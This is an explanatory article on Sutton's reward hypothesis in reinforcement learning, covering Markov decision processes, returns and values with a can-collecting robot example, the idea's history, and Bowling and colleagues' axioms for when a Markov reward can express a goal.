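# The reward hypothesis and reward as an external signal in reinforcement learning

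## Agents, rewards, returns and values in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do by trial and error. The part of the system that learns and chooses actions is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. After each action the agent receives a single number, the reward. The aim is to find behaviour that earns the most reward over the long run. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control simulated gliders and to fine-tune large language models.

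In other kinds of machine learning, a teacher often supplies the correct answer for each example. A reinforcement learning agent has no such teacher, so the reward must specify the whole goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal can be expressed as a number supplied from outside the agent. If that is right, an engineer can specify what an agent should achieve without referring to what it knows, and can later replace one goal with another. Otherwise, some goals need a different notation or must be specified partly outside the reward.

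### The interaction loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, divide time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The record of a run looks like this:

S0, A0, R1, S1, A1, R2, S2, A2, R3, ...

The reward for the first action has index 1 because it arrives with the next state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with the same main title as the textbook, gives that reward index 0, which matters only when comparing formulas. The scheme is very abstract, and only the reward has a fixed form. An action can be a voltage sent to a motor or, in one of the textbook's examples, the decision to go to graduate school, and states vary just as widely.

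The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and a dynamics function:

p(s', r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s' and the reward is r, given state s and action a

For any given state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, nothing earlier affects them. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state has to include whatever in the past still matters for the future. For example, if a motor runs differently after it has overheated, the state must record the overheating. The condition also covers the reward, which may depend on the latest step but not on earlier ones.

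One of the textbook's examples is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is only the component that makes the high-level decisions; other parts of the robot handle navigation and the gripper. There are two states, battery high and battery low. In either state the agent can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery goes back to high.

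Sutton and Barto leave most of the other quantities as letters. Suppose that a search which starts on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and that a search which starts on a low battery runs it flat half the time. Suppose also that waiting brings one can, and that a search which does not run the battery flat finds either one can or three, with equal chances. A search on a low battery then has three possible outcomes:

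| Next state | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| low | 1 | 0.25 |
| low | 3 | 0.25 |
| high, after a rescue | −3 | 0.5 |

Two further quantities follow by addition. Summing over the rewards gives the transition probability, the chance of landing in a particular state:

p(s' | s, a) = Σ p(s', r | s, a), summed over r

For the low state this comes to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Weighting each reward by its probability gives the expected reward:

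r(s, a) = Σ r · p(s', r | s, a), summed over s' and r

Here that is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

The first sum describes how the office and the battery behave, and the second describes how much the results count. The dynamics function contains the information in both. The 1998 first edition of the textbook had separate symbols for transition probabilities and expected rewards. Sutton and Barto dropped them in the second edition, partly because the old notation kept only the average reward, while a learning agent receives actual rewards one at a time. The newer notation treats the reward as another output of the environment.

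### Return and value

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the robot. To compare policies one needs a measure of success over time, and that measure is the return: the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. A plain sum works for tasks that end, such as a game of chess. In a task without an end it can grow without limit, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

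G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + ...

With rewards 0, 0, 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, whereas a reward of 1 on the first step would have counted in full. Each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it, so one can also work backwards from the last reward, getting 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a finite return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case. Murphy interprets the discount as if the interaction had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

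Discounting can change which behaviour counts as best. In an exercise in Sutton and Barto, an agent chooses between two loops. Rewards in the first alternate between 1 and 0, and in the second between 0 and 2. The first loop is better when the discount factor γ is below 0.5, and the second is better when γ is above 0.5, although the environment and the rewards are the same. In another exercise, a maze robot receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and never gets any faster. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. Discounting would fix this, and so would a reward of −1 for each step spent in the maze. The agent's goal therefore depends on how the rewards are added up as well as on the reward function.

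The value of a state is the return that one can expect from it under a given policy. Values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s', r | s, a) [r + γ v(s')], summed over a, s' and r

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. For the best possible policy, the equation uses the value of the highest-valued action instead of the average over actions.

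With the numbers above and γ = 0.9, the robot's best policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Recharging brings no cans, so v(low) = 0.9 v(high). Searching on a high battery brings two cans on average, so v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 v(high) + 0.5 v(low)]. The solution is about 13.79 for high and 12.41 for low. On a low battery the three actions compare as follows, if the robot follows the best policy afterwards:

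| Action | Expected reward now | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| recharge | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| wait | 1 | 11.17 | 12.17 |
| search | −0.5 | 11.79 | 11.29 |

Waiting gives the highest immediate reward, but recharging is the better choice. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But an agent has to choose actions by their value to get the highest return.

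### Reward, value, the designer's goal and what the agent represents

People often use "goal" or "reward" loosely for four different things, and the robot shows how far apart they can lie.

The reward is the number the robot receives at each step, such as the 0 for a trip to the charger, rather than the can it collects. Sutton and Barto compare it to a signal inside an animal's brain, not to the object the animal is after. The value is a forecast of future rewards. An agent has to estimate it from experience and can get it wrong. A robot new to the office may badly overrate a search on a low battery, but this mistake does not change the rewards that the search yields.

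Then there is what the designer wants, presumably an office free of empty cans and a staff who do not have to keep rescuing a robot. The reward function is an attempt to put this into numbers. The −3 makes one rescue as bad as the loss of three cans, and nothing about the office dictates that rate. Suppose the designer had put 0 instead. A rescue then works as a free recharge, and the best policy is to search in both states. The value of a high battery rises from 13.79 to 15.5, so by the measure of its reward the robot does better than before. Meanwhile half of all its low-battery searches end with someone carrying it to the charger. (With these numbers the switch comes at a penalty of about 0.76.)

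Sutton and Barto say that in practice designers tend to find a reward function by trial and error. The designers watch what the agent learns, judge it by the criteria they are trying to translate into a reward, adjust the reward and try again. This procedure makes sense only if the designer's goal and the reward function are different. The difference is sometimes useful. For example, animals cannot directly sense the nutritional value of most foods, so evolution, the designer in this case, equipped them to seek certain tastes instead.

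The trained robot may store five numbers, one for each action available in each state, or just a rule to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, which is enough to produce the best behaviour. Neither version has an entry that stands for cans, recycling or reward. If an engineer stopped the learning and cut off the reward signal, the robot would behave exactly as before. Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximize total reward. This defines the learning problem by setting the standard by which the algorithm is to improve the policy. It does not imply that a trained policy contains that objective, let alone that the agent wants anything.

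In other designs, the agent holds an internal goal and computes its own reward by comparing its state with that goal, as in the first diagram in Murphy. A few pages later, in Murphy's definition of a Markov decision process, the environment sends the reward. Both arrangements are in use. The textbook chooses the second because of a rule about what the agent can change at will.

### Stored values and world models

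A robot that stores only its five numbers is a model-free agent. After each step, it moves the stored number for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached. The 12.41 for recharging, for example, depends on both how fast the battery drains and how much a can counts, and nobody could recover either from that number alone. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the state and reward that follow each action, and works out its policy by simulating courses of action before taking them. Sutton and Barto divide such a model into a part for transitions and a part for rewards. If the office cuts the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 0, the model-based robot has to correct one entry and plan again, whereas the model-free robot has to run its battery flat, perhaps many times, before its stored numbers reflect the change.

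Animals seem to use both planning and habit. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto recount, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely and gave some of them injections that caused nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, and the injected rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. The usual explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that they combined what they knew about the lever with the new worth of the pellet. In a follow-up by Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses reacted the same way, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing, apparently because long practice had made it a habit.

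The two kinds of agent are less distinct than their definitions imply. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows a world model to be quite partial, and requires only that it capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Training without an explicit model can also produce something like one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model-free agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, had internal representations that predicted the long-term effects of its moves. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour.

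*General agents contain world models* (2025) goes further, with a proof about agents that take a goal as input and come within a set margin of the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied range of simple goals. Any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and an observer can extract that model from its policy. The proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and shows that less general agents also carry enough information for an observer to extract a model. Neither result applies to the can-collecting robot, because it has only one goal.

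Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a world model and observed behaviour. The 2025 proof completes the set by deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the least precise of the three because, as Sutton and Barto point out, one policy can be the best for many different rewards. Someone who watched the robot search when its battery was high and recharge when it was low, and who knew everything about the office, still could not tell whether the reward for a rescue was −3 or −30.

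## What the reward hypothesis says and where it came from

A few numbers define the can-collecting robot's task, and the reward hypothesis extends this idea to every goal. Sutton and Barto state the hypothesis as a claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". In their wording, any goal "can be well thought of as" maximizing the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", which is the reward.

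Sutton put the sentence on a web page in 2004. Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, later lectured on it, and Sutton and Barto credit him with suggesting it. They support the hypothesis with examples rather than a proof. They write that expressing goals as rewards has proved flexible in practice, though it might seem limiting. A robot can learn to walk from rewards proportional to its forward motion. A chess program can learn from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

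### The wording

The word "all" makes the claim universal, so a single goal that no reward can express would refute it. But because the claim is about "what we mean by" goals, a defender can reply that the supposed counterexample is not something anyone means by a goal. The phrase also covers people's goals, not just those of engineered systems.

The phrase "can be well thought of as" makes this a claim about descriptions. Someone can accept it without believing that a person saving for a house has a reward number in their head. Teachers sometimes drop the phrase. In a 2024 introductory course at the University of Edinburgh, the hypothesis is that reward maximization can describe all goals, without the word "well". That word implies that the description has to be good, but Sutton's sentence doesn't specify how good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) supplies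 a standard by requiring the reward to rank policies in the same order as the goal does.

The lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* give a slightly different version, in which for any task and any environment, there is a reward function that realizes the task in that environment. This lets the designer choose rewards to suit the environment. Bowling and colleagues instead look for a single reward function that works in every environment. They start from preferences between possible histories (sequences of observations and actions), and these preferences do not refer to any environment.

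"Expected value" means that only the average return counts. A policy with a guaranteed return of 10 ranks below one with an even chance of 21 or nothing, because the gamble averages 10.5. A designer who prefers the guaranteed 10 has to build that caution into the rewards, if that is possible.

"Cumulative sum" means that a gain at one time can make up for a loss at another. The sentence does not mention discounting, but Bowling and colleagues interpret "sum" broadly enough to cover discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. According to Bochman's lecture notes in *Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Littman warned that a reward of −1 per step causes trouble if the agent has a small chance of getting stuck forever. Without discounting, even a one-in-a-million chance makes the expected sum minus infinity, so a policy with this tiny risk ranks no higher than one that gets stuck half the time.

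"Scalar" means a single number. Sutton and Barto suggest also giving the can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things or somebody yells at it. As with the rescue, the designer then has to decide how many cans a yell is worth. The robot receives only the total, so a −1 for a bump counts as much as a −1 for a yell.

### From pleasure and pain to a sum

The idea of receiving a reward signal is older than the idea of adding it up. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine, which Sutton and Barto compare to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat responses followed by satisfaction. When Turing's machine had no instruction for a situation, it would pick an action at random and record it tentatively. A pain stimulus would cancel all tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent.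 These signals had no size and the machine kept no total, so it could not accept a small pain now for a larger pleasure later.

The sum in the reward hypothesis came from control engineering. In the 1950s Richard Bellman and others worked out how to choose actions that minimize or maximize some measure of a system's behaviour over time, and Bellman introduced the Markov decision process in 1957. Most of this work involved no learning. The engineer was assumed to know the system completely and could compute the best policy in advance, so the controller did not need to receive the measure.

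Research on trial-and-error learning nearly died out in the meantime. Several pioneers of neural networks talked about rewards and punishments but built systems that learned from correct answers. Donald Michie was an exception. His tic-tac-toe machine of the early 1960s consisted of matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. After each game, someone added beads to the boxes used or removed some, depending on the result.

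Sutton and Barto, who dedicate their textbook to Harry Klopf's memory, give him most of the credit for the revival. In the 1970s Klopf argued that learning research had come to neglect the hedonic side of behaviour, the drive to get some result out of the environment. He proposed that every neuron treats its excitatory inputs as rewards and its inhibitory inputs as punishments, a more radical idea than the textbook's framework, which gives one reward to the agent as a whole. In 1989 Chris Watkins brought the two traditions together by treating reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, so that the signal from psychology became the quantity whose sum the engineers maximized. Sutton's 2004 sentence extends this formulation to all goals.

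Littman presented the idea with a variation on an old adage, recorded by Bochman. Giving a man a fish is like traditional programming, teaching him to fish is like supervised learning, and giving him a need for fish and letting him work out the rest is like reinforcement learning. Littman also raised doubts, noting that good people do not usually pursue one goal single-mindedly and may need time to find out which goals they ought to have. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions that the field should reconsider. Abel presented the paper to a journal club in March 2026, and the discussion covered reward and its origins, among other topics (SensorimotorAI, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

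### Where the received signal comes from

The word "received" is ambiguous. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the reward is part of what the agent observes, or when the agent could compute it from its observations. They call a goal objective when an outside observer supplies the reward as an additional signal. Neither term refers to whether a goal is a matter of taste.

Suppose the robot has a sensor in its bin and gets a reward of 1 whenever the sensor registers a can. Its goal is then subjective, because anyone with the robot's observations and the rule could work out the rewards. Now suppose the office manager walks around in the evening and types in a reward based on how tidy the place looks. This goal is objective, because the robot's sensors may not register tidiness. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who sees more than the agent does, and who may or may not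 see what the agent does.

An engineer could in principle give the robot the rule for a subjective goal and do without a reward channel. The robot needs that channel when the goal is objective, and the rewards then also carry information about the world. For example, the robot can learn from a low number in the evening that there is a mess it could not detect. This makes it harder to treat the goal and knowledge about the world as separate inputs, since the same signal provides both.

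Outside engineering, it is less clear who could supply the reward. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, observes that external reward is unproblematic in machine learning, because a researcher designs it to communicate what the agent should achieve. But nobody sends an animal such a signal, and it has no obvious way to receive one except through its ordinary senses. Haas cites Juechems and Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, and the animal itself has to turn it into a reward. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, this would make animals' goals subjective. Haas mentions two possible mechanisms. Evolution may have equipped brains to convert certain observations into rewards, and people may also set themselves targets, such as getting married, and generate rewards based on how close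 they are to reaching them.

### McCarthy's definition of intelligence

In 1998 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The reward hypothesis concerns only how to write goals down. But if every goal amounts to maximizing some reward, then a system that could learn to maximize any reward would meet McCarthy's definition. Bowling and colleagues therefore conclude that succeeding at reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. They add that it might also be necessary, since a system that could achieve every goal would have to maximize the corresponding rewards, at least implicitly.

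The reward hypothesis has to hold for any goal, and a program that maximizes one reward, such as winning at Go, has achieved only one. In 2021, Sutton and three colleagues proposed a separate hypothesis, that reward is enough, meaning that pursuing a single reward could be enough to produce general intelligence.

The argument also needs an account of what it means to have a goal, because McCarthy's definition does not settle whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. A householder might credit the thermostat with the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, while an electrician who knows the wiring would not find that description useful. This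 is a considerable qualification, because goals, and therefore intelligence under McCarthy's definition, would depend partly on the observer. Sutton still preferred McCarthy's definition in a 2021 discussion published by AIhub, over an account based on how wide a range of tasks a system can handle.

### Expected utility, hedonism and the desire for reward

The reward hypothesis resembles the expected utility hypothesis of economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order. A utility can belong to a whole course of events, whereas a reward belongs to a single step and has to add up with the others. Imagine a museum robot that should show a visitor each of three rooms exactly once. The utility is simple: 1 for a tour that does this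 and 0 for any other. Bowling and colleagues show how to pay out a utility in instalments:

reward for a step = utility of the history including that step − utility of the history before it

Suppose a visitor who enters the last of three rooms receives a reward of 1 if they have already seen the other two and 0 otherwise. This reward depends on the earlier history, so it is not Markov unless the state records which rooms the visitor has seen. One can therefore accept expected utility and still deny that rewards for single steps can express every goal. But anyone who thinks such rewards can express every goal must also accept expected utility, because maximizing an expected sum of rewards is one way of maximizing expected utility.

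In the reward hypothesis, a reward is a number that no one has to feel. This distinguishes the hypothesis from psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain, although the language of Turing and Klopf suggests a comparison. The hypothesis is compatible with goals unrelated to the agent's own feelings, such as an office free of cans.

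The hypothesis asserts only that a suitable signal exists for each goal, so it also doesn't imply that agents want reward. Haas makes a separate claim about minds, that to desire something is to attach reward or expected value to it below the level of awareness. A person who wants coffee attaches reward to drinking it and expected value to grinding the beans. The person desires the coffee, and the reward explains what that desire consists in.

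### Whether the hypothesis is empty

Almost any behaviour can be made optimal by choosing a suitable reward. Suppose a policy prescribes one action in each state, however pointless. If the reward is 1 when the agent takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise, an agent that follows the policy gets the maximum reward at every step. With γ = 0.9, its return is 10, and a single lapse on the first step reduces it to 9. An engineer could use such a reward to make it optimal for the robot to drive in circles.

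If a goal is just one behaviour, the hypothesis is trivially true. The reward also doesn't help the designer, who needs to know the right behaviour before writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour partly for these reasons. If goals were defined that way, intelligence under McCarthy's definition would consist of carrying out a policy that somebody had already specified.

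The hypothesis makes a substantial claim when a goal ranks many possible outcomes. *On Tasks and Rewards* gives one example, an instruction to reach a target within five steps, or failing that within ten, or otherwise not to bother. Such a goal also determines which of two imperfect results is better, and the reward has to agree with the goal in every such comparison.

The can-collecting robot shows that this can fail. It has two possible actions on a high battery and three on a low one, so there are six policies that always take the same action in the same state, and 720 ways to rank them strictly. Suppose a designer ranks "search on high, recharge on low" first and "wait on high, search on low" second, and that a run may start in either state. A standard result about discounted Markov decision processes is that changing the action in just one state can improve any policy that is not the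 best. But the second-ranked policy differs from the first in both states, so changing its action in one state always gives a lower-ranked policy. Therefore, no reward for single steps in this office can produce the designer's ranking.

A defender of the hypothesis may be right to reply that nobody has such a goal, but giving this reply to every counterexample would make the hypothesis empty again. To avoid that, one has to decide beforehand what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences between histories, and then prove which conditions these preferences must meet for a Markov reward to express them.

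Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on what counts as a reward. If a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, the instalment method works for any preferences that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and Bowling and colleagues accept that the hypothesis is then trivially true. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that scalar Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, cannot express certain kinds of task, including risk-averse ones. The textbook's model of a task restricts rewards in this way, but Sutton's sentence does not. The proof therefore refutes the hypothesis as a claim about that model and leaves open the looser claim that some received signal would be enough.

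### Sutton and Haas on human goals

Sutton and Haas discussed the hypothesis on 22 June 2023 at a conference of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. In *Videos Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2023*, the institute asked whether the hypothesis is a good model of human behaviour and values, and whether it could guide the decisions of individuals and societies. The Varsity also covered the session in *Can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023).

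*Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports that the two agreed that reward is fundamental to decision-making and moral cognition, but disagreed about how reward relates to pleasure and pain and whether to recognize AI agents as individuals. In Taha's account, pleasure and pain are biological signals of reward and value that can differ from the reward itself, as when an athlete endures painful training to achieve a goal. This example does not quite establish the distinction, because an athlete who cared only about pleasure might also accept pain now for greater pleasure later, just as the can-collecting robot gives up immediate reward to recharge. A clearer example would be someone who pursues a goal even though doing so gives them less pleasure in the long run.

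The discussion of morality faces the triviality objection. Taha's example is a person who picks up their litter partly because other people approve. One can test this explanation by watching what the person does when alone. If they still pick up the litter, one can posit an inner reward for doing the right thing. But if they had dropped it, one could just as easily have posited an inner reward for that, so the explanation needs independent evidence of what the person finds rewarding. Neuroscience may provide it. Haas describes experiments in which researchers infer from people's choices how much they value different options, then compare those values with brain activity.

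Sutton and Haas also considered whether a rational agent could set its own goals, including ones that do not maximize reward immediately but serve a longer-term purpose. If that purpose is a larger sum of reward, the hypothesis already covers the new goal as a means to an end, like the trip to the charger. But if people generate rewards by measuring how close they are to targets of their own, as in one of the mechanisms in Haas's guide, a reward could still describe the pursuit of a target but would not explain why the person chose it.

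This freedom has limits, however. Taha's report of the session gives the example of a person who likes pizza and cannot simply decide to dislike it. People can choose whether to eat the pizza, but they have much less control over how rewarding they find it.

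## The conditions under which a reward can express a goal

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice between gambles, and the fifth concerns how a preference between two outcomes is affected when the same event comes before both.

### Four assumptions about Sutton's sentence

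The first assumption is that a goal is a preference ordering over lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories. Each step of a history consists of an observation and an action. The ordering has to cover lotteries because the same policy can lead to different histories. For example, a kitchen robot that always goes to the fruit bowl to bring its owner fruit will sometimes find the bowl empty.

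The second assumption extends the ordering to policies. After n steps, each policy has produced a lottery over histories of length n. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good from some n onwards. A policy that starts slowly can therefore still rank higher. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this rule natural but only one choice among several (Abel also co-authored the theorem). The rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose the owner cares only about a running score, which goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on under one policy and 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on under the other. The policy with the higher score changes at every step, so neither counts as at least as good as the other.

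The third assumption says what "cumulative sum" means. Each kind of step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which shrinks everything that comes after the step:

total = r(t1) + γ(t1)r(t2) + γ(t1)γ(t2)r(t3) + ...

The expected totals rank policies by the same "from some n onwards" rule. If every discount is 1, the rule also covers goals about average reward. A policy that averages a reward of 1 per step overtakes one that averages 0.9 with a head start of 50, and it stays ahead after step 500. Using the same discount below 1 at every step gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode, such as a game.

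The last assumption is that the totals put policies in the same order as the goal does, which is the standard already mentioned for "well thought of as".

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

**Completeness** requires the owner to be able to compare any two lotteries. The owner may find an apple and a banana equally good, but must have a view. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that people may be unable to compare.

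**Transitivity** rules out cycles of preference. An owner who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate must also prefer an apple to chocolate. If the owner preferred chocolate to an apple instead, no set of numbers could represent the preferences, because the apple's number would have to be both higher and lower than the chocolate's.

**Independence** is the axiom that mixing the same alternative into two lotteries does not change which is better. Suppose the owner prefers an apple to a banana and can choose between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second a banana. The owner must prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked.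 If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better. The axiom initially made people sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result.

**Continuity** requires a break-even point. If the owner prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to nothing, then some chance of an apple, with nothing otherwise, must be exactly as good as a guaranteed banana. This axiom is why each utility can be a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that without it, the other three axioms still give utilities, but each utility may be a list of numbers. These lists follow dictionary order, so the second numbers matter only if the first are equal.

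Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function exists if and only if preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the break-even points supply its numbers. Take four histories, of which an apple followed by a banana is the best and nothing is the worst. For each of the four, one asks the owner what chance of the best one, with nothing otherwise, would be just as good:

| History | Break-even chance | Utility (chance × 2.5) |
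|---|---|---|
| apple, then banana | 1 | 2.5 |
| apple | 0.8 | 2 |
| banana | 0.4 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |

The factor of 2.5 is arbitrary and only makes the numbers easier to read.

These four axioms are already enough for the instalment method, whose rewards may depend on the whole history. With h·t for history h followed by step t, the instalment is:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The apple earns 2 − 0 = 2 and the banana after it earns 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once. But a banana on its own earns 1, so the robot cannot work out the reward for a banana without knowing what came before it. In general, it might need to remember the entire history. With ten kinds of step there are 10^20 histories of length 20, and the four axioms do not connect their utilities.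 Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or an observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

### The fifth axiom and the theorem

A Markov reward assigns an event, such as getting a banana, the same number whatever came before it. This is possible only if preferences about what follows a step are systematically related to preferences about the same things without the step. Bowling and colleagues call this condition temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting a step t before two lotteries multiplies the difference in their utility by γ(t), which is the same for every pair of lotteries.

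This seems to presuppose utilities, but one can state it purely in terms of preferences. Suppose A is better than B by as much as C is better than D. Then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which rearranges to u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). An even chance of A or D is therefore exactly as good as an even chance of B or C, and the owner can confirm this without thinking about numbers. Uneven chances express a ratio in the same way. With t·A for step t followed by A, the axiom says that these two lotteries are equally good:

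- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, the probabilities are equal, and the axiom requires that the owner not mind which of two histories the extra step delays. For the apple, as shown below, γ is 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Let A be a banana and B nothing. Both lotteries are then worth about 1.67. The first is a 2/3 chance of an apple followed by a banana (2/3 × 2.5), and the second is a 2/3 chance of an apple and a 1/3 chance of a banana (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1).

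The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a utility function represents them, gives the empty history 0 and obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The proof starts by comparing step t followed by h with step t followed by nothing. By the fifth axiom, the difference between them, u(t·h) − u(t), is γ(t) times the difference between h and nothing, or γ(t)u(h). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, r(t) cancels out of u(t·A) − u(t·B), leaving γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)), as the axiom requires.

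The rewards are unique except for their scale. Doubling them all leaves the goal the same, but adding 1 to each makes long histories better relative to short ones, and so expresses a different goal.

With the owner's utilities, r(apple) = 2. An apple followed by a banana is worth 2.5, so 2 + γ(apple) × 1 = 2.5 and γ(apple) = 0.5. These two values fix the utility of every other history that starts with an apple and continues with something of known utility. For instance, two apples in a row must be worth 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.

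Now suppose the owner has no use for a second apple, so two apples are worth only 2. This requires γ(apple) = 0, but the value of an apple and a banana requires γ(apple) = 0.5. No discount satisfies both, so no Markov reward expresses the goal. A Markov reward can express it if the state records whether the owner has already had an apple. A first apple and a further apple then count as different steps, with rewards of 2 and 0. The first apple keeps its discount of 0.5, so two apples total 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and an apple and a banana total 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5.

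The robot may not need this record to predict anything, since the bowl, the floor and the battery can behave in the same way whether or not the owner has eaten an apple. A state without the record can therefore have enough information to predict the future but not enough to compare possible futures. The information a state needs depends on the goal as well as on the world. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable to assume that a state with enough information for prediction also has enough for comparison, but this example is an exception.

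*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general method for constructing such a state. It treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same situation and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. It may produce infinitely many states even when the environment has only a few. In the extreme case, the state records the entire history, and the reward is as hard to compute as the instalments were.

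Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that builds the rewards and discounts from preferences. It sorts the single steps, and each step done twice in a row, from worst to best, and finds their utilities by searching for break-even points. The number of operations grows only a little faster than the number of kinds of step. If u(t) is not 0, the theorem's formula then gives the discount:

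γ(t) = u(t·t) / u(t) − 1

With two apples worth 3, this is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. But the method works only for preferences that satisfy the axioms. For the owner who has no use for a second apple, the same calculation gives 2/2 − 1 = 0. The resulting reward would make a banana after an apple worthless too, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

### Why the discount may vary

The apple's discount of 0.5 describes how much the owner still cares about more fruit after an apple. It doesn't represent impatience or a chance that the interaction will end, which are the usual explanations for discounting. If a banana leaves the owner's appetite unchanged, its discount is 1, so the two fruits need different discounts. A banana followed by an apple is then worth 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

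The mathematical reason is a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call memorylessness, under which A is at least as good as B if and only if the same holds when step t comes before both. The utility functions with and without the step therefore represent the same preferences, so they can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The constant is the reward for the step. The multiplier need not be the same for every step, so a constant discount is an additional assumption.

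Stronger conditions lead to simpler formulas:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| none | any number |
| memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| temporal γ-indifference with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γu(h) |
| additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| path-obliviousness | potential of the last state − potential of the first |

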